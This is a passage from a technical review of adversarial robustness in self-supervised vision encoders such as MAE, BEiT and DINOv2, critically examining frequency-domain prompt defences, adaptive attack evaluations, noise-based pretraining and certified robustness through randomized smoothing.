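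Results from frozen encoders may also be a poor guide to fine-tuned ones. When Pulfer and colleagues attacked the original MAE and gave the resulting images to a fully fine-tuned version, that version's accuracy was 77.1% with the classification attack and 87.3% with the feature attack. This suggests that fine-tuning changes many of the directions in which the network is fragile, but it doesn't show that the fine-tuned MAE is robust, because the attacker never used its gradients. Huang's ranking comes from fine-tuned models, so a different order among frozen ones doesn't contradict it.

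### A defence that depends on secrecy

*Robustness Tokens* reports much better results for defended DINOv2 models, and these need the same caution. The defence leaves the encoder's weights alone and adds ten learned vectors r to the sequence of patch vectors. Training maximises

cos( f([r, x]), f(x) ) + cos( f([r, x′]), f(x) )

so the features of both the clean image x and the attacked image x′ stay close to the original clean features. It needs only 1,600 images. For ViT-B, accuracy under PGD rose from 0.0% to 50.0% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 0.9% to 46.4%, while clean accuracy fell by only 0.3 points.

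The attacker in these tests knew the encoder but computed the perturbations without the added vectors. An attacker who obtained r, or trained similar vectors, could include them in the attack. *Robustness Tokens* acknowledges this possibility and notes how quickly the vectors can be trained. The scores therefore measure how well a secret change protects a public model and are not evidence that DINOv2's features are robust.

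### Seven methods that don't reconstruct

In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy compared a supervised ResNet-50 with seven ResNet-50 models trained with contrastive, self-distillation or related methods. None of the seven predicts masked patches, as MAE and BEiT do, so the study's results apply to reconstruction targets only by analogy.

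On ImageNet, the researchers averaged results over 18 attacks computed separately for each image and 16 universal perturbations, each a fixed pattern added to every image. The table shows the share of its clean score that each model lost. For segmentation and detection, the backbone (the pretrained network) was frozen. The PGD column instead shows accuracy at a budget listed as 0.25, presumably in units of 1/255.

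| Model | ImageNet, PGD accuracy | ImageNet, average loss | Segmentation, PASCAL VOC | Detection, INRIA Person | Detection, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 42.4% | 46% | 74% | 79% | 56% |
| BYOL | 39.6% | 48% | 75% | 80% | 55% |
| VICReg | 42.4% | 48% | 74% | 84% | 57% |
| Barlow Twins | 42.4% | 49% | 73% | 75% | 50% |
| SimCLR | 26.6% | 53% | 74% | 85% | 60% |
| DINO | 25.7% | 55% | 76% | 75% | 58% |
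| Supervised | 35.3% | 55% | 78% | 79% | 67% |
| SwAV | 26.5% | 57% | 75% | 76% | 56% |

Çağatan and colleagues conclude that the self-supervised models are generally more robust on ImageNet, but this holds for only four of the seven. SimCLR, DINO and SwAV do worse than the supervised model under PGD, and at four times the budget every model's accuracy is at or below 1.5%. The averages also mix attacks of very different strength. Changing one pixel lowers the supervised model's accuracy only from 76.1% to 73.3%, while another attack reduces every model's accuracy to zero.

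Robustness on ImageNet predicts robustness on other classification datasets well when the backbone stays frozen. For attacks computed per image, the rank correlation between accuracy lost on ImageNet and accuracy lost on the other datasets is 0.79 with a frozen backbone, but only 0.12 after fine-tuning. Under a one-step attack on CIFAR-10, the supervised model lost a smaller share of its accuracy than any other model when the backbone was frozen (53%), but a larger share than any other after fine-tuning (35%). The detailed fine-tuning results call for caution because the supplement lists identical per-image attack scores for six datasets.

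In segmentation, the supervised model still loses the most, but all eight losses are within five points of one another. In detection, the supervised model ranks in the middle on INRIA Person and clearly last on COCO. Çağatan and colleagues suggest that attacks on segmentation mainly exploit the large task-specific network on top of the backbone. That can't be the only reason, because Kowalczuk and colleagues reduced DINOv2's segmentation score to almost nothing when the backbone had only one linear layer on top.

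The broad type of training objective predicts little about robustness, and changing the architecture can matter as much as changing the objective. MoCo v3 lost less than DINO with ResNet-50 (46% against 55%) but more with ViT-B (51% against 42%). Three versions of MoCo, all contrastive, lost 71%, 52% and 46% with the same ResNet-50.

Two further results bear on other differences between MAE and BEiT, namely pretraining length and colour augmentation. Longer pretraining did not make these methods more fragile. MoCo v3's accuracy under the small PGD attack rose from 37.9% after 100 epochs to 42.4% after 1,000. Colour augmentation may improve robustness, since BYOL kept 53% of its clean accuracy under the same attack, but 40% when trained without colour distortion. This fits the suggestion that BEiT's colour changes explain some of its lead over MAE, although the two versions of BYOL differed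 by only four points when averaged over all the per-image attacks.

### Beyond BEiT and PeCo

The claim that semantic targets are more robust has direct support only for BEiT and PeCo, after fine-tuning and against very small perturbations. Extending it to I-JEPA, DINOv2 or EVA is speculation, and the results for frozen encoders point slightly the other way.

A meaningful target can also come from a network that is easy to attack. When Pulfer and colleagues attacked CLIP's features, the model's accuracy at matching photographs to class names fell from 56.0% to 0.03%. EVA and BEiT v2 learn to predict CLIP's features from clean images, so their training doesn't reward them for being more stable than CLIP.

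BEiT v2 and iBOT are good candidates for a proper test because both exist as ViT-B/16, the network Huang and colleagues used. Fine-tuning them the same way as MAE and BEiT and running AutoAttack at 0.5/255 would show whether the ranking extends to learned features. Without that test, a developer who picks one of these encoders for its accuracy has no reason to expect it to be robust too.

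## Can a frequency-domain prompt repair a pixel-trained model at test time?

Huang and colleagues propose defending MAE without changing its weights, by adding a learned pattern, called a visual prompt, to the image's medium and high frequencies before classification. They argue that filling those frequencies with patterns learned from the dataset leaves an attacker less room for a perturbation there. On ImageNet-1k, at a budget of 1/255, the defence raises MAE's accuracy from 1.9% to 69.3% under PGD but only from 0.0% to 15.9% under AutoAttack. Clean accuracy falls from 83.6% to 82.7%.

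### How the defence works

The researchers first run the training images through the pretrained encoder E and sort them into 1,000 clusters with similar features. Each cluster i has an average feature vector c_i and its own learned pattern p_i. A new image x gets the pattern of the nearest cluster:

k = argmin_i ‖E(x) − c_i‖₂²

The defence adds this pattern to the image's Fourier coefficients and transforms back:

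x_p = F⁻¹( F(x) + m · p_k )

The mask m is 0 below Huang's boundary of 28 cycles per image width and 1 above it, so the pattern leaves the coarse content unchanged. The classifier M then processes both versions of the image, and the defence adds their class scores:

M(x) + λ · M(x_p), with λ = 1

Huang and colleagues learn the patterns by minimising cross-entropy loss against the true labels on prompted training images. They don't mention using attacked images in this training. Adding the two sets of scores mainly protects clean accuracy, which is 80.5% with the prompted image alone.

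The argument about room for perturbations has a problem. The Fourier transform is linear, so the formula for x_p simplifies to

x_p = x + q_k, where q_k = F⁻¹(m · p_k)

The defence therefore adds the same faint pattern q_k to every image in a cluster. If an attacker changes x by δ, x_p also changes by δ, so the attacker keeps the same budget at every frequency. The pattern can help only by moving the image to a point where the classifier's decision is harder to change.

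### Results on MAE

The main comparison is with class-wise adversarial visual prompting (C-AVP), which adds patterns directly to the pixels. Chen, Lorenz and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Prompting for Adversarial Robustness*, learn one pattern δ_i for each class, using attacked as well as clean images. At test time, C-AVP tries every pattern and predicts

i* = argmax_i f_i(x + δ_i)

where f_i is the classifier's confidence in class i. On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 and a budget of 8/255, it reached 34.8% under PGD, but clean accuracy fell from 94.9% to 57.6%. A single pattern learned only from clean images left accuracy under PGD at 0%.

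Huang and colleagues report these results for MAE on ImageNet-1k. The C&W scores may not use the 1/255 budget.

| Defence | Clean | PGD | Momentum | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6 | 1.9 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 0.0 |
| C-AVP | 50.2 | 31.3 | 34.0 | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| Frequency prompts | 82.7 | 69.3 | 69.2 | 56.8 | 15.9 |
| Frequency prompts, differentiable selection | 82.7 | 53.8 | 53.3 | 68.6 | 14.0 |

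C-AVP has to try 1,000 patterns per image here, which probably explains the memory failures. On the smaller datasets, under AutoAttack at 4/255, the frequency prompts scored 32.0% on DTD's textures, compared with 25.4% for C-AVP, and 23.0% on CUB200's bird photographs, compared with 12.7%. The frequency prompts also barely changed clean accuracy.

C-AVP's result on DTD suggests an error in the evaluation, because accuracy was 46.0% on clean images and 55.1% under PGD. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so a working attack cannot raise accuracy by nine points.

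### Is the robustness real?

AutoAttack found an adversarial example within the same budget for at least 77% of the images that survived PGD. This gap between the attacks alone doesn't prove that the prompts cause gradient masking, because 20-step PGD left an equally large relative gap for the undefended supervised model at 0.5/255.

More suspiciously, the prompts reversed the order of the two attacks on MAE. PGD was stronger than C&W against the undefended model, leaving 1.9% accuracy compared with 5.9%, but weaker once the prompts were added, leaving 69.3% compared with 56.8%. The prompts are trained to minimise cross-entropy, which rewards confident predictions. High confidence can mask the gradient that PGD normally follows, while affecting C&W's margin loss less. The order did not change for the supervised model, BEiT or PeCo, which suggests that gradient masking inflates MAE's accuracy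 under PGD more than theirs.

A further obstacle for gradient attacks is the choice of cluster. The argmin picks one pattern outright and has no useful gradient, so PGD cannot work out how to change the choice. Huang and colleagues respond with a version that replaces the argmin with Gumbel-softmax sampling. In its usual form, this technique mixes the patterns with weights

w_i ∝ exp( (g_i − ‖E(x) − c_i‖₂²) / τ )

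where g_i is random noise and a small τ makes the mixture close to a single pattern. Gradients can now reach the selection step. Accuracy under PGD falls to 53.8% and under AutoAttack to 14.0%, and the researchers conclude that the robustness does not come from gradient masking.

Their test shows that the missing gradient through the argmin is not the only source of the measured robustness, but it does not rule out gradient masking. Accuracy under C&W rose from 56.8% to 68.6%, even though a usable gradient through the selection should help the attacker. The random noise may be interfering with the attack, or the weights may be so close to 0 and 1 that their gradients vanish. The test also changes the defence, whereas an attacker could use the smooth version only to compute gradients and then try the resulting images on the original defence.

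### Does the pattern carry the class label?

The patterns could protect MAE even if image frequency plays no special role. In a linear classifier that gives class i the score w_iᵀx + b_i, adding the pattern q_k to an image x changes that score by w_iᵀq_k, which is the same for every image in the cluster. If most of a cluster's training images show zebras, training with labels will favour a pattern that raises the zebra score.

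Suppose the correct class leads by 3 points and an attack can reduce the lead by 5. The undefended classifier fails. If the cluster's pattern adds 4 points to the lead, the classifier is still correct, with a lead of 2. The pattern helps because it carries information about the likely class and the attack doesn't change which cluster is chosen. If the attacker could move the image into a cluster dominated by another class, the 4 points would go to that class, and the correct class would be behind by 1 even before the 5-point reduction.

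A vision transformer is not linear, but Chen, Lorenz and colleagues observed the same effect in a ResNet-18, which is also nonlinear. Adding one class's pattern to an image of another class could shift the prediction towards the pattern's class, which they compare to a backdoor. With separately trained class patterns, clean accuracy dropped to 19.7%. Penalizing patterns that made images of other classes look like the pattern's own class helped most.

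Huang's patterns have ample capacity to encode labels. Each contains about 143,000 adjustable numbers, while an average cluster has only about 1,280 training images. A single pattern shared by all images cannot carry information about a particular image's class, and it reached only 3.8% under AutoAttack, compared with 15.9% for the cluster patterns. About three quarters of the gain therefore depends on choosing a pattern for each image. Using 500 clusters instead of 1,000 lowered the result to 12.2%, and using 1,500 lowered it to 9.2%. ImageNet-1k also has 1,000 classes, but three settings are too few to show that the match matters.

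One could test this explanation by removing the patterns and keeping the clusters. For each class i, the defence would add β · log P(i | k) to MAE's ordinary score, where P(i | k) is the share of class i among the training images in cluster k and β weights this term. If robust accuracy stayed similar, the content of the patterns would hardly matter.

Using class information in this way is legitimate, because combining two sources of evidence can make a classifier more robust, provided the attacker cannot easily corrupt both. The encoder that selects the cluster therefore also needs to withstand attack.

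### What an attack on this defence should include

An attacker designs an adaptive attack with full knowledge of the finished defence. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-evaluated nine defences that adjust the image or the network at test time. All nine were less robust than reported. Robustness fell from 51.0% to 3.7% for one defence and from 69.7% to 33.7% for another. Four of the defences made already robust networks easier to fool.

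One of the nine, which resembles Huang's defence, changed each image to raise the classifier's confidence in the label it had already predicted. Its reported accuracy was 79.2%, but an attack that uses only predicted labels reduced this to 66.6%, the same accuracy as without the defence. The higher confidence had flattened the loss without changing the classifier's decisions.

For Huang's defence, an adaptive attack should try to change the cluster and the classification together. It could pick a target cluster j and maximise

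L( M(x + δ) + λ · M(x + δ + q_j), y ) − β · max( 0, d_j − min_{i≠j} d_i )

within the perturbation budget, where d_i = ‖E(x + δ) − c_i‖₂² and y is the correct label. The first term makes the classifier fail with pattern q_j. The second penalises the attack until j becomes the nearest cluster, so that the defence really does select that pattern. The attacker would repeat this for several nearby clusters, including the original one, and count only images that fool the complete defence.

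The recommendations by Croce and colleagues add several checks:

- Transfer attacked images from the undefended MAE. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails, so a transfer test should use the changed image with the highest loss instead.
- Run attacks that need no gradients, including one that uses only the predicted label.
- Run PGD with several losses and restarts on the complete defence, and replace the argmin with a smooth approximation when computing gradients.
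- For the Gumbel-softmax version, average the gradients over many random draws or fix the random seed.

An image should count as robust only if it survives every attack tried, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends. Even these attacks may be insufficient. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose developers had already attempted adaptive evaluations, and they argue that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

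Croce and colleagues warn that attacks developed for fixed networks, such as AutoAttack, are not guaranteed to work on defences that adapt to each image. The 15.9% is therefore an upper limit on the defence's robust accuracy. It may be less inflated than some of the scores they overturned, because Huang's defence looks up a stored pattern instead of running a long optimisation for every image, and because AutoAttack's gradient-free part can change the image's cluster by trial and error. But the adversarially trained ViT-B classified about half the images correctly at four times this perturbation budget, so the prompts cannot replace adversarial training.

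### Does the defence confirm the frequency explanation?

Huang and colleagues varied where the pattern could go. Their results for MAE are the strongest argument for a role of frequency:

| Pattern | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium and high frequencies (default) | 82.7 | 69.3 | 15.9 |
| Low and medium frequencies | 83.7 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| All frequencies | 80.5 | 26.6 | 3.2 |
| Learned as pixel values | 78.3 | 10.5 | 0.9 |

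Patterns without high frequencies hardly help. This fits the finding that small changes to fine detail affect MAE strongly, since a defender can exploit that sensitivity as well as an attacker can. But clean accuracy also barely changed, so these patterns may simply have had little effect on the classifier's scores. The result shows which patterns can influence MAE, but it doesn't show which frequencies the attacks use.

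The other two rows are harder to explain by frequency. A pattern covering all frequencies could match the default by leaving the low ones at zero, yet it did much worse. Pixel values and Fourier coefficients can represent exactly the same patterns, because each converts into the other without loss. If the two versions otherwise match, the difference between 10.5% and 26.6% must come from the training process. The optimiser scales its steps separately for each learned number, so it can reach a different pattern when those numbers are Fourier coefficients.

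If the defence worked by correcting a weakness specific to MAE, the other models should gain little. They gain a lot:

| Model | Clean, before and after | PGD, before and after | AutoAttack, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 81.8 → 81.1 | 8.8 → 45.0 | 0.1 → 11.9 |
| BEiT | 83.2 → 83.4 | 6.9 → 30.7 | 0.0 → 5.7 |
| PeCo | 84.5 → 83.9 | 13.1 → 35.4 | 0.1 → 8.9 |
| MAE | 83.6 → 82.7 | 1.9 → 69.3 | 0.0 → 15.9 |

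MAE gains the most, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that the prompts suit it best. But the supervised model, which relied less on fine detail in their tests, gains twice as much as BEiT under AutoAttack. MAE also overtakes the other three models instead of just catching up. The prompts must therefore also help in a more general way than by repairing MAE's frequency weakness.

Class information might explain the gains, though it doesn't neatly predict their order either. If each model formed clusters from its own features, the supervised model's clusters should match the classes best, so that model should gain more than MAE. The paper doesn't say whether all four models used the same clusters. Repeating the low-pass test with the prompts in place would test more directly whether the defence reduces MAE's reliance on fine detail.

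### Prompts for phase and amplitude

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Phase and Amplitude-aware Prompting*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) separate the amplitude (strength) and phase (position) of each wave that makes up an image. They associate phase with an object's structure and amplitude with its texture. When they restored the original phase of attacked CIFAR-10 images, a normally trained ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 0% to 47.8%. Restoring the amplitude instead raised it to only 13.4%.

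Their defence (PAP) learns a phase pattern and an amplitude pattern for each class from clean and attacked images. It classifies the image once, looks up the patterns for the predicted class c, and classifies the changed image:

x_p = F⁻¹( φ_x + p_φ,c , A_x + w · p_A,c )

Here φ_x and A_x are the image's phases and amplitudes. Training adjusts the weight w according to how well each kind of pattern works against attacks. For normally trained networks, w ended at zero, so their defence uses only phase. Shifting the phase moves the waves already in the image, whereas Huang's method adds the same picture every time.

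Xu and colleagues also re-tested the earlier defences on the normally trained ResNet-18. They ran AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. The last two columns show results for an adaptive attack that includes the prompts, run against retrained versions of each defence.

| Defence, CIFAR-10 | Clean | AutoAttack | Adaptive, 20 steps | Adaptive, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8 | 0.0 | – | – |
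| Huang's frequency prompts | 94.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| C-AVP | 92.7 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAP | 87.1 | 37.3 | 28.0 | 17.6 |

Huang's method scored near zero on a convolutional network with tiny images and a budget eight times larger, so those scores don't contradict the 15.9% on MAE. They show that the benefit doesn't automatically carry over. With the frequency prompts, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 kept 32.4% accuracy under the adaptive attack, compared with 44.9% without them under AutoAttack, so the prompts probably made that network easier to fool.

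PAP's results also need caution. Doubling the number of attack steps lowered accuracy from 28.0% to 17.6%, so even longer attacks would probably lower it further. The adaptive attack, as Xu and colleagues write it, uses the patterns of the correct class, while the defence uses those of the predicted class, so the attack is not designed to make the defence select the wrong patterns.

The results in the main AutoAttack column apparently come from an attacker who didn't know the prompts, and such an attack is easy to disrupt. Blurring the attacked images was alone enough to raise the undefended network's accuracy from 0.0% to 25.9%.

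### Later defences for CLIP

More recent work on test-time prompts mostly concerns CLIP. In *TAPT*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) adjust learned prompts separately for each test image. They make CLIP's predictions more consistent across several random views of the image and match the features to statistics precomputed on ImageNet. They report gains of at least 48.9 points under AutoAttack.

Many evaluations attack CLIP without its defence and then test whether the defence can correct the resulting images. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) uses this set-up and justifies it by assuming that attackers know the public model but not the defence. That may be realistic for some services, but the scores then depend on the defence staying secret, as with *Robustness Tokens*. Even under this assumption, *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) finds that existing defences become much less effective as attacks get stronger.

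A few papers test attackers who know the defence. *ATAC* (2025), which corrects CLIP's image features directly, reports that some robustness remains under adaptive attacks. *ADAPT to Robustify Prompt Tuning Vision Transformers* (2024) examined earlier defences that train prompts on attacked images. These defences' robust accuracy fell to nearly zero once the attack included the prompt in each gradient step.

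## What happens when noise or attacks are added to training?

Several groups have changed how pixel-trained networks are pretrained, rather than adding prompts at test time. They add noise or attacks to the input and keep clean pixels as the target. If ordinary fine-tuning follows, this gives almost no protection at 4/255, the usual attack budget in ImageNet research. Large gains require a defence that also acts at test time, or fine-tuning on attacked images.

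### Removing noise instead of filling gaps

*Beyond Pretrained Features* describes noisy image modelling, which replaces the masks with Gaussian noise n on every pixel:

x̂ = x + σ · n

An encoder and a decoder learn to recover the clean image x from the noisy image x̂. The researchers trained both MAE and SimMIM this way and kept the other training settings. They drew the noise level σ at random, with a mean of 75 brightness levels and a standard deviation of 15, because networks trained at one fixed noise level denoised poorly at others.

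The method bears on the frequency explanation. The target still contains all of the image's fine detail, but the noise hides most of that detail in the input. Suppose that a wave has variance S across photographs and the noise adds variance N. The best linear estimate of the clean wave multiplies the noisy coefficient by

S / (S + N)

Gaussian noise has equal power at every frequency, while the power of photographs falls roughly with the square of frequency, so this factor shrinks as detail gets finer. For photographs whose brightness has a standard deviation of 50 levels, the factors are approximately:

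| Cycles per image width | Factor with σ = 70 | Factor with σ = 140 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 28 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 56 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 112 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

With σ = 70, the factor falls to one half at about 28 cycles, the boundary Huang and colleagues set between low and medium frequencies. A trained network can do better than a linear filter, for example by recognising an edge and redrawing it sharply, but faint detail is still less useful to it. If dependence on faint detail makes MAE fragile, pretraining with noise should help.

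The researchers pretrained ViT-B models for 800 epochs, fine-tuned them for 100 and attacked them at 4/255. PGD ran for 10 steps.

| Model | Treatment of test images | Clean | Fast gradient sign | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | None | 83.05 | 28.29 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| MAE | Hide 75% and refill | 44.96 | 36.38 | 11.58 | 2.58 |
| Noise-trained MAE | None | 82.58 | 31.66 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
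| Noise-trained MAE | Denoise, σ = 70 | 78.68 | 53.66 | 34.61 | 23.24 |
| Noise-trained MAE | Denoise, σ = 140 | 70.69 | 53.12 | 39.82 | 33.70 |
| SimMIM | None | 83.62 | 30.38 | 1.13 | 0.00 |
| Noise-trained SimMIM | None | 82.76 | 31.90 | 2.02 | 0.00 |
| Noise-trained SimMIM | Denoise, σ = 70 | 76.23 | 51.84 | 33.41 | 21.70 |
| Noise-trained SimMIM | Denoise, σ = 140 | 68.76 | 51.67 | 37.45 | 32.46 |

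On untreated test images, the noise-trained models score 0.00% under AutoAttack, the same as MAE and SimMIM. This is weak evidence against the frequency explanation, because the attack is too strong to show differences between the models. Under the milder PGD attack that Xie and colleagues used, a network pretrained to remove noise kept about twice as much accuracy as MAE. Training with noise may therefore reduce MAE's extra fragility without making the network secure.

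SimMIM and MAE both predict pixels, but in the table SimMIM keeps 1.13% accuracy under PGD and MAE keeps 0.25%. Both scores are close to zero, but the difference suggests that something besides the pixel target adds to MAE's weakness, such as its masking, its architecture or per-patch normalisation.

### Using the decoder to clean test images

The defence in *Beyond Pretrained Features* keeps the decoder after pretraining and classifies a possibly attacked image x′ as

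c( D( x′ + σ · n ) )

Here D is the frozen pretrained encoder and decoder, and c is the classifier, which has its own fine-tuned copy of the encoder. The added noise is meant to overwhelm the attacker's perturbation, and the decoder then removes both. With σ = 70, the noise level is 17.5 times the largest change the attacker can make to any colour value.

For the noise-trained MAE, this step raises AutoAttack accuracy from 0.00% to 23.24% with σ = 70 and to 33.70% with σ = 140. Clean accuracy falls by 3.9 and 11.9 points, respectively. The operator can trade clean accuracy for robustness without retraining by choosing σ at test time. Classification is slower because every image passes through the denoiser first.

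Nearly all of the gain at this budget therefore comes from using the pretrained network as a filter, not from better features in the classifier. However, the researchers fine-tuned the defended classifiers on denoised images, so the comparison between versions with and without the defence is confounded by a difference in fine-tuning.

With σ = 70, the filter's reconstructions typically differ from the original image by about 11 brightness levels (a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 27.43 decibels), while the attacker can change a value by at most 4. The defence therefore replaces a small error designed to fool the classifier with a larger one that is much less harmful.

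Ordinary MAE can't do this. When 75% of each test image was hidden and MAE filled it in, the typical error was about 23 levels, and the classifier lost nearly half its clean accuracy. MAE also learns to predict only hidden patches, so it reconstructs visible ones badly. Retraining it to predict all patches improved the reconstructions but still didn't give an effective defence.

### How strong were the attacks on this defence?

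Random noise makes a defence harder to evaluate, because the gradient changes with every draw. An attacker can average it over K draws:

(1/K) · Σ_k ∇ₓ L( c( D( x + σ · n_k ) ), y )

The random part of the average shrinks by a factor of the square root of K. The researchers ran the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences, which averages over 20 draws by default, on 5,000 images. They don't mention any averaging for PGD, so the PGD scores are less trustworthy. With σ = 70, accuracy is about a third lower under AutoAttack than under PGD.

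AutoAttack's version for randomised defences omits Square Attack, which needs no gradients. This matters here because the gradient must pass through the classifier and then the whole denoiser, a chain so deep that useful information can get lost. Further tests could send the gradient around the denoiser, as if it returned its input unchanged, or restrict the attack to coarse patterns, which a denoiser mostly lets through. As with other test-time defences, the 33.70% is best read as an upper limit.

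In a separate test with a budget of 2/255, the researchers gave the attacker the exact noise that the defence would use. Robust accuracy then hardly rose as σ increased, and it peaked much lower than when the attacker didn't know the noise, though still above the undefended model's. So the noise protects the classifier partly by being unpredictable. This is more defensible than relying on a fixed secret, because the defence draws new noise each time, so an attacker can't steal it in advance. But an attacker may be able to retry. If the classifier mislabels an attacked image on 20% of draws, submitting it ten times gives an 89% chance of at least one error.

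### Noise with a guarantee

A certificate proves that a classifier is robust within a stated distance, which a failed attack cannot do. *Denoising Masked AutoEncoders Help Robust Classification* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2022) pretrains networks for certified robustness. It adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 on the 0–1 scale, about 64 brightness levels, and hides 75% of the patches. The network must restore the clean pixels of every patch, visible or hidden.

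The certificate applies to a smoothed classifier g, which classifies many noisy copies of an image with the network f and returns the most common answer:

g(x) = argmax_c P( f(x + η) = c ),  η ~ N(0, σ²I)

Let p_A be the probability of the most common class and p_B that of the runner-up. No change with an l2 size below

R = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Shifting the image slightly also shifts the cloud of noisy copies slightly, and two heavily overlapping clouds can't produce very different votes. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

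Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so Wu and colleagues estimate them from 10,000 noisy copies of each image, with a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong. Even if every copy gets the same label, they can conclude only that p_A is at least 0.9993, which limits R to about 3.2σ. The table below gives the percentage of 1,000 ImageNet images that the fine-tuned ViT-B classifies correctly and certifies at each radius. The zeros come from the limit on R.

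| σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 78.1 | 69.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 73.0 | 64.8 | 57.9 | 47.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 58.0 | 53.3 | 47.1 | 41.7 | 35.4 | 22.5 |

These radii cover the budgets at which MAE failed. On a 224×224 colour image, an l∞ change of 0.5/255 has an l2 size of at most 0.76. The 57.9% of images certified at radius 1.0 are therefore safe from every such attack, whereas MAE with ordinary fine-tuning kept 1.6% accuracy under AutoAttack. A radius of 1.5 covers l∞ changes of up to 0.99/255. At 4/255, the l2 size can reach 6.1, far beyond any radius in the table.

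A network pretrained on pixels can thus be robust to small perturbations, though it loses some clean accuracy and needs many predictions per image. It is less clear how much of this robustness comes from pretraining, because Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned on noisy images and penalised the network when its prediction for one noisy copy differed from its average prediction. For their ViT-L, the extra penalties raised certified accuracy at radius 1.5 from 45.8% to 53.7%. They don't report results for an ordinary MAE fine-tuned in the same way.

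The only direct comparison with MAE uses frozen encoders. With σ = 0.25, a linear classifier on MAE features correctly classifies 32.5% of images and certifies 13.3% at radius 0.5. With the noise-trained encoder, these figures are 58.7% and 45.3%. Pretraining on noise makes the features more stable under noise. But the MAE encoder was not trained on such noise, and fine-tuning it on noisy images could remove much of its disadvantage.

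An earlier system used a diffusion model to remove the noise and a large BEiT to classify the result. It had about ten times as many parameters as the ViT-B and certified 71.1% of images at radius 0.5, compared with 69.6% for the ViT-B. At radius 1.5, it certified only 38.1%, compared with 47.8%. The token-trained classifier gave no clear advantage, but the two systems differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the reconstruction target.

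### Attacking the images during pretraining

Noise points in random directions, while an attack points in the direction that hurts the network most. Training on attacks might therefore teach a more useful kind of stability. As one of their comparisons, Huang and colleagues pretrained MAE on attacked images. For each batch, they choose the masks and then take four gradient steps that change the visible patches to make the reconstruction worse. The network then learns to predict the clean hidden patches from the attacked visible ones:

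min_θ 𝔼[ max_δ L_pix( h(E(x_visible + δ)), x_hidden ) ]

E is the encoder, h the decoder and θ their weights. The attack needs no labels, and it leaves the hidden patches alone because the encoder never receives them. Ordinary fine-tuning follows. These are the percentages for the original MAE and for the adversarially pretrained one:

| Images and budget | Clean | PGD | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
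| ImageNet-1k, 1/255 | 83.6 → 83.7 | 1.9 → 8.4 | 5.9 → 7.2 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| DTD, 4/255 | 72.4 → 70.4 | 39.4 → 41.9 | 43.4 → 37.5 | 5.2 → 9.1 |
| CUB200, 4/255 | 81.8 → 78.0 | 17.8 → 24.3 | 23.4 → 35.8 | 0.2 → 5.4 |

Huang and colleagues suggest that gains on ImageNet are smaller against C&W and AutoAttack because these attacks generate perturbations differently from PGD. But two of AutoAttack's four parts are versions of PGD, so a simpler explanation is that AutoAttack finds adversarial examples that 20-step PGD misses. On the two smaller datasets, accuracy under AutoAttack rises by four to five points, while clean accuracy falls by two to four.

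The attack used in pretraining also differs from the one used at test time. A perturbation that degrades the predicted pixels may not change the predicted class, so a network can learn to resist attacks on reconstruction and remain vulnerable to attacks on classification. Fine-tuning then optimizes accuracy on clean images only.

### MIMIR

A method called MIMIR uses the same kind of attack in pretraining but relies on adversarial fine-tuning afterwards, which means training on attacked images with their correct labels. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIR*, attack the visible patches with a single step at a budget of 8/255. They then minimise

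‖x − x̂‖² + λ · I(x + δ, z)

where x̂ is the reconstruction of the clean image and z is the encoder's output. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing z reduces uncertainty about the attacked image x + δ. Exact values are impractical to compute for images, so the training uses a substitute measure of statistical dependence, with λ = 0.00001.

The penalty is meant to make the encoder forget the perturbation. If x and δ are independent, Xu and colleagues argue, the information in z is the sum of a part about x and a part about δ:

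I(x + δ, z) = I(x, z) + I(δ, z)

Good reconstruction keeps z's information about x high, so lowering its total information about x + δ must lower its information about δ. This assumes that the total equals the sum of the two parts, which isn't true in general. For example, if x and δ are independent coin flips worth 0 or 1 and z is their sum, z carries 1.5 bits about x + δ but only 0.5 bits about each flip. When x and δ are independent, the total is never smaller than the sum of the parts, so lowering it still limits how much z can contain about the perturbation. The assumption of independence is harder to defend, since an attacker computes δ from x.

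Their other argument uses a lower bound. For ten equally common predicted classes,

I(x + δ, z) ≥ log₂ 10 − H_b(p) − p · log₂ 9

where p is the probability that an ordinary classifier labels the attacked image and its reconstruction differently, and H_b(p) is the entropy of an event with that probability. Low mutual information would therefore force the two labels to differ often. But the right side is never more than log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and an encoder needs far more than that to rebuild a photograph. In practice, the bound places no constraint on p, so the case for the penalty depends on experiments.

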